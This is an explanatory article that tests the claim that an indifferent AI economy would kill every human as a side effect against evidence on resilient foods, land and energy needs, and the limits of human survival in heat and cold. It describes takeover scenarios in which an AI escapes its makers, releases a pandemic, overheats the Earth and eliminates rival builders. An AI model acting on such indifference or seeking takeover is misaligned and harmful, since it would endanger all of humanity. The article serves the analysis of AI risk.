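# Resilient foods, human adaptability and the argument that AI would kill people as a side effect

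## What is the dispute about?

Side-effect extinction is the death of every human as a by-product of what artificial intelligence does for other purposes. Some writers on AI think this is the most likely result of building machines that outdo people at every mental task. Their critics answer that people are numerous, live almost everywhere and can change what they eat. These critics can also point to a small research field that studies how to feed the world if farms or factories fail. The two sides disagree about how much human adaptability counts against the prediction.

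### The argument for extinction as a side effect

The best-known advocates of the argument are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In September 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Soares summed up the argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that when AIs care nothing for people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". On The Great Simplification (2025), a podcast about energy and ecology, he compared people to the ants that die when builders who have nothing against them put up a skyscraper.

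For this to happen, AIs must first be able to run an economy without human labour. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls such AIs self-sufficient, meaning that they and their mines, factories and robots would maintain themselves and keep multiplying even if a plague killed every human. Before that point, an AI that ruined the human world would lose its own supply of electricity and chips. The AIs must also be indifferent to human survival, giving it no weight for or against anything they do. Whether training would produce such AIs is a separate, large debate, and the question of adaptability arises only if it would. Finally, the AI economy has to grow. The usual reason to expect growth, given in MIRI's *The Problem*, is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system will tend to gather them.

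The remaining step in the argument relies on physical limits. People tolerate a narrow range of temperatures, and their crops need light, land and water. "Most transformations of the world aren't survivable", Soares said on the podcast The Great Simplification. When the host asked whether this applied even to people deep in the Amazon or near the North Pole, Soares said it did.

The book's middle chapters tell of an AI named Sable that escapes its makers, builds microscopic factories and finally overheats the Earth. The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* describes solar cells darkening the sky and crops failing, while tiny fusion generators copy themselves every hour until the oceans boil and only machines can stand the temperature. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises the same stage as an AI covering the Earth with power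 plants and solar panels. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an illustration and do not predict these particular events.

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, an essay that offers no measurements, Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out that solar and wind power redirect heat that sunlight was delivering anyway, whereas fossil and nuclear power add new heat. Fusion generators would add heat too. Because radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, a planet that has to shed more heat settles at a higher temperature. If machines add a fraction f to the heat that the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the average surface temperature, now about 288 kelvin (15 °C), is multiplied by the fourth root of 1 + f, as long as clouds, ice and the greenhouse effect stay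 as they are. An addition of one tenth would raise it by about 7 °C, and an addition equal to the absorbed sunlight would raise it by about 54 °C.

Those two figures are just over three doublings apart, so an economy that doubled its energy use every year would go from the lower to the higher in under four years. The oceans would delay the warming. Solar power avoids most of this heat but competes with crops for light. In a variant of the argument, Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), AIs intercept the sunlight in space.

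The label "side effect" fits some parts of this scenario better than others. Sable also starts a pandemic well before the seas boil, so disease has already reduced the population by the time the heat kills people. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds it convincing that most courses of action open to a superintelligence would kill everyone as a side effect, and gives three examples: using up the oxygen in the air, running operations that produce a lot of waste heat, and making sure that nobody builds a rival AI. In the last example the AI would kill people on purpose, even if without hatred, and a change of diet would not protect them. The side-effect argument proper is narrower and in one way more disturbing, because it requires no attack. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write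 that an AI would most probably consume the Earth for resources and wipe out humanity in the process.

Kraus objects that the book leaves open how hard it is to give AIs safe goals, whether a hostile AI would win, and what would happen in the years before one existed. These objections concern events before the machines are in charge. Those who argue from human adaptability grant that the machines take charge and grow, but dispute that everyone would then die.

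### The reply, and the research behind it

About 8.3 billion people are alive, in climates from desert to tundra. To kill them all, a disturbance has to reach every inhabited place and defeat everything people there try in order to survive. A study of AI and extinction by the research institute RAND also makes this point. The most concrete support for this reply comes from work on resilient foods. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, a review by García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025), uses the term for ways of producing large amounts of calories and nutrients during a catastrophe in which ordinary farming could not feed the world. Such a method must be able to reliably feed a significant part of the world's population, keep up production while resources are scarce, and grow fast enough to be ready before stored food runs out. Candidates include old methods, such as moving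 crops to warmer regions, fishing, or grazing cattle on grass, and industrial ones, such as making sugar from wood or growing edible microbes in tanks on natural gas.

The food system could feed more people even without new foods. Farm animals eat 36 per cent of the calories in the world's crops, and another 9 per cent go to biofuels and other uses. García Martínez and colleagues report that if people ate all of those calories instead, the supply of calories would rise by about 70 per cent, enough for up to four billion more people. They add that people cannot digest everything animals eat, especially grass and hay.

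Two engineers, David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, started the field with their 2014 book *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*. Denkenberger later co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which has produced much of the research since. ALLFED's founding concern is famine after a disaster. If a catastrophe cuts food production by 5 per cent or more, ALLFED expects hunger to kill far more people than the catastrophe itself.

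The research deals mainly with two kinds of disaster. The first is a sunlight-loss scenario (called an "abrupt sunlight reduction scenario" in the literature), in which a volcanic eruption, an asteroid or comet impact, or the burning of cities in a nuclear war puts soot or sulphates into the stratosphere, where they can stay for years. The ground below gets darker, colder and drier. In the most severe nuclear winters modelled, production of the main staple crops falls by about 90 per cent in the worst year.

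In an industry-loss scenario ("global catastrophic infrastructure loss"), sunlight is normal, but electricity and the industry that depends on it fail worldwide. The proposed causes are electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, solar storms, coordinated cyberattacks, and a pandemic so deadly that workers stay away from power stations. Farms then lose fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. García Martínez and colleagues cite estimated yield losses of 48 per cent for maize, 41 for soybeans, 37 for wheat and 35 for rice. A full-scale nuclear war could cause both scenarios at once.

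### Has ALLFED considered AI as a cause?

Research on resilient foods has considered AI as a danger, but only as something that could set off a disaster already on its list. García Martínez and colleagues name rapid progress in AI as a possible risk factor for industry loss, through large-scale cybercrime and new biological weapons, and note that other researchers think it raises the risk of nuclear war. ALLFED's *How catastrophes impact access to food* likewise treats cyberattacks as a growing danger as AI becomes more powerful. *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures*, which summarizes Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues (2025), lists AI as a possible cause alongside war, volcanoes and pandemics, but the triggers in the paper's abstract are eruptions, nuclear winter, asteroids, extreme weather, the collapse of an Atlantic current system and breakdowns in trade and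 farm supplies. In an older line of work, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* compares spending on resilient foods with spending on AI safety, so it treats AI as a competing priority rather than a cause of hunger.

An indifferent AI economy fits neither scenario well. Industry booms for purposes that have nothing to do with people, yet farms may still lose their fertiliser and fuel because chemical plants and refineries are being used for something else. Sunlight may fall, as it does after a volcanic eruption, but volcanic particles settle within a few years, whereas machines would keep adding the panels that block the light. Temperatures may also rise, while research on sunlight loss deals with cold. The field's results therefore have to be assessed one food at a time, by checking which conditions of the old world each food depends on.

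### Most people, everyone, and the survivors' future

People arguing about AI and extinction often conflate the claims that most people would die, that everyone would die, and that any survivors would lose control of their future. Human adaptability bears differently on each claim.

ALLFED's programme aims to prevent mass death, which is the hardest thing to ask of resilient food because feeding billions of people takes ships, factories and governments that act quickly and at scale. If the programme failed and a disaster killed 99 people in every 100, some 83 million would still be alive. Resilient food would have failed terribly as a plan for saving lives, but the prediction that everyone dies would also have been wrong.

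The defenders have less to show when the question is extinction, since one community that can feed itself and raise children is enough to prevent it. Dispersal then matters more than numbers, and it helps most when the fates of separate communities are independent. If a hundred communities each have an independent 90 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. If a single cause determines whether they all die out, the chance is 90 per cent. Local famines and wars resemble the independent case. A planet that keeps getting hotter is much closer to the shared one, because a valley that is safe this year may not be safe in ten years. Soares's answer about the Amazon and the North Pole assumes the shared case, while the adaptability reply requires at least a few places to remain survivable for a long time.

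Food does the least to give survivors control over their future. García Martínez and colleagues argue that feeding people could help to keep parts of complex civilisation going, and *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* counts a collapse without recovery among the harms to prevent. But the survivors of a volcanic winter would have the land, the mines and the ruins of industry to themselves, whereas people who survived an AI expansion would share the planet with the economy that had displaced them and might never get any of it back. Yudkowsky and Soares say on their book's website that even the unlikely scenarios in which AI keeps people alive would mostly be catastrophic. A reader could accept that and still think the book's title is an overstatement.

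How much resilient foods could help against an indifferent AI economy depends on industrial capacity and time. Growing microbes in tanks takes steel, electricity and spare parts, all of which an AI economy would also use. Foods that need little industry mostly need a tolerable climate instead. The world's food stocks would feed its population for only about six months, so replacement production would have to grow from almost nothing within that time or feed fewer people. After an eruption or a nuclear war, resilient foods would have to sustain people for several years, until the sky cleared. If the disruption grows for as long as the AI economy does, there would be no recovery to wait for, and a food that works at 7 °C of warming would have to keep working after the economy had doubled a few more times.

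## How much of the Earth's land, sunlight and matter do people need?

Enthusiasts for rapid AI development often reply to the extinction argument that the solar system is big, so an AI economy would have no reason to touch the little that people use. They are right that people use little. Someone who eats 2,100 kilocalories a day takes in 8.8 million joules, an average of 102 watts, so 8.3 billion people need about 840 gigawatts. Yudkowsky, who rejects the reply, gives the same figures rounded to 100 watts and 800 gigawatts.

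The energy in everyone's food is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight the Earth intercepts. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 1,360 watts per square metre, according to NASA Earth Observatory, and the planet blocks as much of it as a flat disc with a radius of 6,370 kilometres would. The total is about 173,000 terawatts (a terawatt is 1,000 gigawatts). *Solar power arriving to earth from the sun (worldwide average)*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database, gives 175,000 terawatts, of which clouds and the ground reflect about 31 per cent.

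The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. At a distance d from the Sun, the light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², of which a planet of radius r covers πr², so the planet's share is r²/4d². Yudkowsky considers AIs that enclose the Sun in a Dyson shell, a hypothetical layer of solar collectors that catches all its light. Leaving a hole to let sunlight reach the Earth would reduce the energy they collect by the same fraction. He thinks AIs with no interest in people would not give up even that much.

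### From sunlight to food

Farming is an inefficient way to turn sunlight into food. Leger, Matassa and colleagues (2021), in *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production*, collected yields for the world's nine most produced staple crops. A square metre of wheat yields 1,390 kilocalories a year and a square metre of maize 2,640. At 1,700 kilowatt-hours of sunlight per square metre a year, the middle of the range they consider, wheat turns just under 0.1 per cent of the sunlight into food and maize about 0.18 per cent. Photosynthesis stores only a small part of the light that falls on a leaf, and a field has no leaves for much of the year. Plants also use much of the energy they store to grow roots, stalks and husks, and only about 34 per cent of a soybean plant's mass is edible.

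Farm animals add a second round of losses, because they burn most of their feed to stay alive. They also take up most of the farmland. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025) puts agricultural land at 4.8 billion hectares in 2023, more than a third of all land. Permanent meadows and pastures made up 3.2 billion hectares of that, and cropland 1.6 billion. Cropland per person fell from 0.24 hectares in 2001 to 0.19 in 2023.

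Ecologists also measure land use by how much plant growth people take. Net primary production is the carbon that plants fix in a year minus the carbon they release through respiration. Human appropriation of net primary production is the harvest plus the growth lost when fields and towns replace wild vegetation. Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* that people appropriated 11.7 of a potential 62.3 gigatonnes of carbon on land in 2020, or 19 per cent. The share was 68 per cent on cropland and 15 per cent on grazing land. Population Connection, a group that campaigns on population growth, reports a higher figure of 30 per cent for 2025.

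Encyclopedia.pub gives a conversion of 32,800 joules per gram of carbon, so 11.7 gigatonnes of carbon a year is about 12 terawatts. People therefore take about fourteen times as much energy from plants as their bodies need. Straw, wood, animal feed, biofuel and waste account for most of the difference.

A plant-only diet would need much less land. If wheat, rice, maize and soybeans each supplied a quarter of a person's 767,000 kilocalories a year, then at the yields that Leger and colleagues report, each person would need 138 square metres of wheat, 132 of rice, 73 of maize and 190 of soybeans. These crops would also provide about 100 grams of protein a day. For 8.3 billion people, the total is 440 million hectares. That is a low estimate, because the yields are skewed towards the countries that grow the most and the total leaves out vegetables, seed and fallow land. If a third of the food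 were wasted between field and plate, the total would rise to 660 million hectares.

Bacteria grown on solar electricity could provide protein from far less land than crops. In one design that Leger and colleagues analyse, solar farms power electrolysers that split water, and the bacteria feed on the hydrogen and on carbon dioxide drawn from the air. A last step filters out nucleic acids, which can cause gout. Each stage loses energy. A solar farm converts about 5 per cent of the sunlight on its whole site into electricity, partly because there are gaps between the panels. Electrolysis retains about 70 per cent of the electricity it uses, the bacteria retain 32 per cent of the energy in the hydrogen, and filtering retains 46 to 63 per cent of the energy in the bacteria. After subtracting the energy needed to run the facility, up to 0.4 per cent of the sunlight ends up as food, two to four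 times as much as with maize or wheat.

On those figures, a hectare in a sunny place could supply more than 500 people with 80 grams of protein a day, while a hectare of soybeans could supply 40. About 17 million hectares, an area the size of Tunisia, could provide all of humanity's protein. But 80 grams of protein contains only about 320 kilocalories, and nobody can live on protein alone. If wheat, rice and maize supplied the other 1,780 kilocalories, the total would be around 340 million hectares, so the land saving is modest unless factories also replace starch and fat. The bacterial efficiencies also come from laboratories, and the calculation leaves out the energy needed to build the factories. The 2025 review *Microbial Proteins* says that microbial protein needs 10 to 100 times less land than livestock, but the saving is smaller compared with soybeans, which need less land than livestock.

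| Food supply for 8.3 billion people | Million hectares | Share of all land |
|---|---|---|
| Present cropland and pasture | 4,800 | 37% |
| Present cropland | 1,600 | 12% |
| Wheat, rice, maize and soybeans, a third wasted | 660 | 5% |
| The same crops with no waste | 440 | 3.4% |
| Bacterial protein plus cereals | 340 | 2.6% |
| Bacterial protein only (an incomplete diet) | 17 | 0.1% |

### People as raw material

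In a much-quoted line, Yudkowsky says that an AI need not hate people to destroy them, because they are made of atoms it can use for something else. People contain very few of the Earth's atoms. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) estimates the mass of humanity at 0.43 gigatonnes, about 54 kilograms per person. The Earth's crust weighs roughly 2.7 × 10²² kilograms, about 60 billion times as much.

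Even among living things, people account for only about 0.01% of the carbon. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) finds 0.06 gigatonnes of carbon in humans, 0.1 in livestock and 450 in plants, out of about 550 in all life. Burning every living thing would release about as much energy as the Earth intercepts from the Sun in 29 hours, so life would be of little use as fuel to an economy that can collect sunlight.

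Peters (2025) calculates in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* that surrounding part of the Sun with solar panels would take 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon. That is 300 billion times the mass of humanity and nearly five times the mass of the Earth's crust. AIs building on that scale would gain almost nothing from human bodies, but they would have to take whole planets apart, possibly including the Earth.

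### Why a climate cannot be left over

The argument from the size of the solar system treats human needs as a quantity, and for land this makes some sense. An owner could fence off 660 million hectares and use the rest for something else. But the fenced fields would share air, temperature and rain with the land around them, and dust or poison from outside would settle on their soil. Oxygen shows that people need certain conditions as well as quantities. A person uses a little under a kilogram of it a day, so the atmosphere holds several hundred thousand years' supply for everyone alive. But lungs need oxygen at a certain pressure, so people would suffocate while much of that supply remained.

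By the fourth-power law of radiation, machines would warm the Earth's surface by 3 °C if they released about 5,000 terawatts of heat, equal to 4.2 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Feedbacks from water vapour and melting ice would reduce the heat needed for that warming, perhaps by more than half. The world's commercial energy use is now about 20 terawatts, so even 5,000 terawatts is only eight doublings away.

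An AI economy would give up less than one terawatt by sparing the energy in people's food. Keeping the planet within 3 °C of its present temperature would also limit the total new heat it could release on Earth for as long as people lived there. An economy that would otherwise release 100,000 terawatts of heat on the planet would have to forgo at least 95 per cent of that. The limit applies to the combined heat from all operators, so one AI that respected it would achieve little if the others did not.

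The forgone growth could happen elsewhere in the solar system, however, so AIs would lose much less in the long run. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), informal notes from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, therefore treats the loss mainly as delay. It estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow the industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Even if AIs preserved the Earth, they would probably give up less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. These figures are guesses that aren't based on a model. It is easier to defend the claim that AIs would give up more by preserving the Earth than by keeping people alive in a shelter, possibly on a planet whose oceans have boiled.

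Yudkowsky's estimate for leaving a hole in the Dyson shell, 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output, is too low for a similar reason, because it counts only the sunlight that would pass through. A shell between the Sun and the Earth must eventually shed nearly all the energy it absorbs as heat, which radiates in every direction unless the builders steer it. With the hole open, the Earth would receive its ordinary sunlight and about as much again in infrared. By the fourth-power law, that would warm it by at least 54 °C. An Earth-sized screen that let visible light through and reflected infrared could prevent this, but it would have to be built and held in place. This correction supports Yudkowsky's conclusion, since sparing people would take more resources than he estimated, though the total may still be tiny compared with the Sun's output.

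Peters also finds that life on Earth could persist only if the collectors lay beyond the Earth's orbit. A complete swarm near that orbit would heat the planet by 140 °C, according to Business Today's *Kardashev's Curse*. The partial swarm, more than twice as far from the Sun as the Earth, would warm the Earth by less than 3 °C while generating 4 per cent of the Sun's power, some 90 million times the sunlight the Earth intercepts. AIs could therefore have an enormous supply of energy and leave the Earth tolerable, provided that they considered its temperature when placing the panels.

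Human industry is a milder example of the same problem. Crops cover only 12 per cent of the land, but *Breaching planetary boundaries* (2025), which simulated the world's vegetation for every year since 1600, found that people had pushed ecosystems past their local limits on 60 per cent of it. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026) finds that humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, limits meant to keep the Earth about as stable as it has been since farming began. The human population has kept growing meanwhile, so the boundaries are a poor guide to how much damage people can survive. One of the two boundaries not yet crossed concerns the ozone layer, which is healing because governments agreed to ban the chemicals that were thinning it. They did so because they cared what ultraviolet light does to living things,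 and an indifferent AI would not have that reason to stop.

In a sealed shelter, people would need certain amounts of power, water and material rather than a habitable environment outside. *Thermodynamic Constraints on Electromicrobial Protein Production* (2022) notes that bacterial protein can be grown in a closed system without arable land. The small estimates of what people need would then apply again, for as long as the cooling and air supply kept running and someone could get spare parts.

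## How much heat, cold and hunger can the human body survive?

People who live outside a sealed shelter are exposed to whatever temperature the surface reaches, and they can cope with far more cold than heat. Clothing and fire protect them from the cold. In very hot, humid air they have to shed heat, and beyond a certain point they need powered cooling or have to move somewhere cooler.

### The theoretical limit for heat

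A resting adult produces about 100 watts of heat and has to lose it at the same rate. In mild weather, much of it passes into the surrounding air or leaves as infrared radiation. When the surroundings are hotter than the skin, heat flows into the body, and only evaporating sweat can cool it. Each gram of sweat that evaporates removes about 2,400 joules, so a person at rest needs to evaporate about 150 grams an hour to shed 100 watts.

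Physical work makes heat much harder to survive. Foster, Meade and Matthews (2025), in *The physiology of survival*, give the example of someone doing heavy labour in ordinary clothes, in the shade, at 40 °C. The worker's body produces 250 watts per square metre of skin, the hot air adds 23, and breathing removes about 4, which leaves 269 for sweat to remove. An adult with 1.8 square metres of skin would have to evaporate about 0.7 litres of sweat an hour, not counting any that drips off.

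Sweat evaporates more slowly in humid air. The wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity in one number, is the reading of a well-ventilated thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. Evaporation cannot cool anything below this temperature. Air at 35 °C and 100 per cent humidity has a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, and so does air at about 45 °C and 50 per cent humidity.

*An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (Sherwood and Huber, 2010) gives the best-known limit for heat, a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. The body's core stays near 37 °C and loses heat to the skin only if the skin is cooler, normally 35 °C or below. When the wet-bulb temperature is above 35 °C, skin at 35 °C cannot lose heat to the air, however wet or windblown it is, so the skin warms and the core warms with it. By the time the skin is at 37 or 38 °C, the core has reached 42 or 43 °C, which kills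 even fit people. A 70-kilogram body that could shed none of its heat would warm by 1 °C about every 40 minutes and reach 42 °C in three and a half hours.

People often quote the limit of human survival in heat as six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. The six hours is the interval between readings in the weather data that Sherwood and Huber used. They say the temperature limit could be off by a degree or two. Waiting for nightfall would not help much, because in humid heatwaves the wet-bulb temperature at night is usually only 2 to 3 °C below the daytime peak.

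The heat limit assumes a person who is naked, soaked, motionless, in the shade and exposed to gale-force wind. Most people in a heatwave are in conditions that cool them less.

### What volunteers have endured

Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects*, tested the 35 °C limit at Pennsylvania State University. Volunteers in T-shirts and shorts swallowed a capsule containing a thermometer and pedalled in a climate chamber at about the effort of everyday chores. Every five minutes the researchers raised either the temperature or the humidity, until the volunteer's core temperature began to climb. This always happened below a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. In humid air it happened at 30 to 31 °C, and in hot, dry air at 25 to 28 °C, because the dry air heated the skin faster than sweat could cool it.

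The chamber had almost no wind, which made it harder for the volunteers to cool down, and no sunshine, which made it easier. The volunteers lived in a place with mild summers, so people used to tropical heat might do better.

Five-minute steps don't show whether a body's temperature would stabilise given more time. The University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance* describes an experiment that kept 12 volunteers at 42 °C and 57 per cent humidity, a wet-bulb temperature of about 34 °C. Many could not finish the planned nine hours. Grist, an environmental news site, reports that the study found the body can no longer keep its temperature steady above a wet-bulb temperature of 26 to 31 °C, much the same range as at Penn State.

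*Core temperature-dependent leukocyte and neutrophil responses during prolonged heat exposure* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes the largest of these experiments. More than a hundred healthy young adults sat and did light office work at wet-bulb temperatures of 32 to 35 °C, with warm drinks throughout and a sandwich after three hours. A trial ended early if someone's core temperature reached 39 °C, or if they showed severe symptoms or strain on the heart. People stayed for eight hours at 32 and 33 °C, and for between 2.8 and 8 hours at 34 and 35 °C. So a healthy person at rest can survive a few hours close to the theoretical limit, but researchers could not ethically continue a trial long enough to find out how much exposure would be fatal.

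Researchers rely on models of the body to study deadly conditions and frail people. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* (Vanos and colleagues, 2023) calculates survival limits between 25.8 and 34.1 °C wet-bulb for young adults and between 21.9 and 33.7 °C for older ones, depending on humidity and sun. The University of Sydney's *Deadly heat stress conditions already occurring* (2026) reports that researchers applied a model of this kind to six heatwaves, in Mecca, Bangkok, Phoenix, Mount Isa, Larkana and Seville. They found that all six passed the survival limit for at least some people, most often older people in direct sun, although the wet-bulb temperature never exceeded 31 °C. Each heatwave except the one in Mount Isa, Australia, coincided with at least 1,000 deaths.

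Those were disasters, but nearly all of greater Phoenix's roughly five million people survived. The models predict what happens to someone who stays in the heat, and most people found shade or a cooled room.

Lu and Romps (2023), in *Is a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C the correct threshold for human survivability?*, argue that the limit can also be too low. A core temperature that starts to rise may level off at 39 or 40 °C, which a fit adult can survive. Death becomes likely if it levels off at about 42 °C. Lu and Romps calculate the heat index at which a healthy, acclimatised adult walking in the shade in a light breeze would start to overheat, and the index at which they would die. The heat index is the air temperature that would feel the same at a fixed, fairly low humidity. Overheating begins at an index of 71.5 °C, which accurately predicts when the Pennsylvania volunteers began to overheat,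 and death comes at about 93 °C. For people outdoors in the shade, a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C falls between these two thresholds. Indoors, where the air barely moves, a person exerting themselves would typically die at a wet-bulb temperature below 35 °C.

### Why cold is easier to survive

People in some cultures have gone naked through winters close to freezing. *Living Naked in the Cold* (2023) uses measurements of human metabolism to assess three of these cultures, and concludes that their members could have maintained their body temperature for well over 115 days a year on average, about the length of a winter. The body keeps heat in by narrowing the blood vessels in the skin, and makes more by shivering. Shivering uses energy from food, so cold and hunger together are worse than either alone.

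Cold water is much more dangerous than cold air because it conducts heat about 20 times as well. In *Loss of α-actinin-3 during human evolution provides superior cold resilience*, researchers put young men in water at 14 °C for up to two hours in total, with short breaks. Among men who had inherited muscles without the protein α-actinin-3, 69 per cent kept their core temperature above 35.5 °C, compared with 30 per cent of those with the protein. According to the paper, clothing, houses and behaviour matter more than bodily adaptation in coping with a cold climate.

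Bodies hardly adapt to cold at all, according to the historian Heggie (2019). She describes two Antarctic studies in *Blood, race and indigenous peoples in twentieth century extreme physiology*, under the heading "Cold is technology; heat is biology". Allan Rogers, the doctor on an expedition that crossed Antarctica in the 1950s, recorded the men's clothing to see whether they needed less of it as the months went by. The analysis took 13 years and found no sign that they did. Another researcher found that men on dog-sledge journeys in Antarctica had acclimatised to heat, because they worked so hard that they sweated.

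Clothing is a simple technology because the body supplies the heat and the clothes only have to slow its escape. Insulation equal to an ordinary suit keeps the skin roughly 9 °C warmer than the air when the wearer sits still, and nearly 40 °C warmer during heavy work. More layers increase the difference without using any power. *Paleolithic eyed needles and the evolution of dress* (2024) reports that loose clothes give little protection from wind, and that eyed needles, which can sew close-fitting layers, accompanied the spread of people into Siberia and on to the Americas. These needles first appear in Eurasia about 40,000 years ago. *Early Paleoindian use of canids, felids, and hares for bone needle production* (2024) describes later ones from Wyoming, which hunters made from the bones of small animals. With furs, snow houses and a diet heavy in meat, people lived in the Arctic for thousands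 of years without industry. People could dress for a 10 °C fall in temperature, although it would ruin most harvests.

People have few comparable protections against heat. Foster and colleagues explain that a fan in air hotter than about 35 °C blows heat onto the skin and often does more harm than good. A bath at 20 °C works well, but the bather's temperature rises again within an hour or two, and standing water warms in hot weather. Foster and colleagues conclude that only a cooler place or cooled air produces a large and lasting reduction in stored heat.

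Some cooler places need no power. A few metres underground, the temperature stays close to the yearly average. A cellar in a region that now averages 12 °C would be at about 24 °C after 12 °C of local warming, and would protect people from the worst summer days. In the tropical lowlands, which already average about 27 °C, the same warming would bring a cellar to the high 30s, too hot to protect anyone.

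Cooling only a shelter takes little energy. An air conditioner that moves three units of heat for each unit of electricity could remove one resting person's heat with 33 watts, plus the power needed to remove heat that leaks in through the walls. Keeping compressors and a power supply working for years is harder. Sherwood and Huber point out that in such a climate a power failure would threaten lives, and that air conditioning would not protect people who work outdoors, most livestock or wild plants and animals.

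### How much of the Earth would stay habitable?

Peak wet-bulb temperatures vary little from place to place. In Sherwood and Huber's data for 1999 to 2008, the most common annual maximum was 26 to 27 °C and no place exceeded 31 °C. Deserts are hotter than rainforests but much drier, so the two have similar peaks. In their climate simulations, the peaks rise by about 0.75 °C for each degree of global warming. Because the peaks are so similar, a large part of the world approaches the limit at about the same time.

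| Global warming | What crosses a limit | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | Healthy adults walking in the shade begin to overheat regularly in some places | Lu and Romps |
| 4 °C | Tens or hundreds of millions of people face such conditions at least once a year | Lu and Romps |
| 4 °C | Up to three billion people could face heat in which core temperature keeps rising | Foster and colleagues, citing earlier work |
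| 7 °C | The first small zones pass 35 °C wet-bulb | Sherwood and Huber |
| 10 °C | Nearly half of today's habitable land becomes uninhabitable | Sherwood and Huber |
| 10 °C | 62% of people live where a healthy adult would overheat at least once a year, and 1.7% where one would die | Lu and Romps |
| 11–12 °C | Zones that pass 35 °C wet-bulb cover the homes of most people | Sherwood and Huber |

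Sherwood and Huber measure warming from about 2000, while the other estimates use a pre-industrial baseline, a difference of almost 1 °C. The two figures for 4 °C are much further apart than that. Part of the gap is probably because Lu and Romps assume a breeze and people who are used to heat, while limits measured in climate chambers reflect nearly still air.

Estimates for 10 °C of warming differ in what they assume overheating does to people. If it is usually fatal, nearly half the land becomes uninhabitable. If healthy adults can survive it, more than 98 per cent of people live in places where such an adult could survive outdoors in the shade every day of the year. The pessimistic figure is a better guide to how many people would die, because the old, the ill and people who have to work would die well before a fit adult at rest. The optimistic figure matters more for extinction, and it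 implies that heat alone would come nowhere near killing everyone.

Sherwood and Huber estimate that the world was perhaps 10 °C warmer than today in the Paleogene, the period that followed the dinosaurs, with wet-bulb temperatures of up to 36 °C. Mammals survived, although the large groups were on average about ten times lighter early in the period than later, when it was cooler. Smaller bodies shed heat more easily, which could explain the difference, but so could changes in food supply.

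Soares's two examples of remote places, the Amazon and the North Pole, would fare very differently. In Lu and Romps's simulation of 10 °C of warming, the Amazon is one of four regions where conditions become lethal to a healthy person at least once a year, along with the Congo Basin, the Sahara and the Arabian Peninsula. High latitudes would stay survivable for much longer, but they too would get closer to the limit. Sherwood and Huber find that at about 10 °C of warming, peak wet-bulb temperatures in Siberia exceed any in the tropics today. If those peaks kept rising by 0.75 °C per degree of global warming, another 5 °C or so of warming would bring the Siberian lowlands to a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C.

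As the planet warmed, people could survive in the mountains for longer than on the plains around them. In hot, humid weather the wet-bulb temperature falls by roughly 3 to 4 °C for each kilometre of altitude, so the highest wet-bulb temperatures on a plateau at 3,000 metres would be about 10 °C lower than on the coast. At 15 °C of warming, people could probably still live through the summer on the high plateaus of Tibet, Ethiopia and the Andes, and in Greenland and Antarctica. If machines released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the average surface temperature would be 69 °C, and people could not live in the open anywhere.

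### How long people last without food

Hunger kills far more slowly than heat. *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, a study of a hunger strike by asylum seekers in Germany, gives an average survival time of two to three months for someone of normal weight who takes water but no food, and about a week for someone who takes neither. Body fat is the main reason people can survive so long without food. A 70-kilogram man might carry 10 kilograms of fat, which holds about 90,000 kilocalories. *The physiology of survival: Fluid and food* (2025) puts the needs of a resting adult at about 1,400 kilocalories a day, so the fat would last him about 64 days. Muscle supplies additional energy, and metabolism slows during starvation.

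In 1920, many people refused to believe that Irish hunger strikers in Cork could still be alive without being secretly fed. In *Death from Starvation*, the physician Macfie (1920) replied that a man named Succi had fasted for 45 days and that nothing in physiology ruled out a very long fast.

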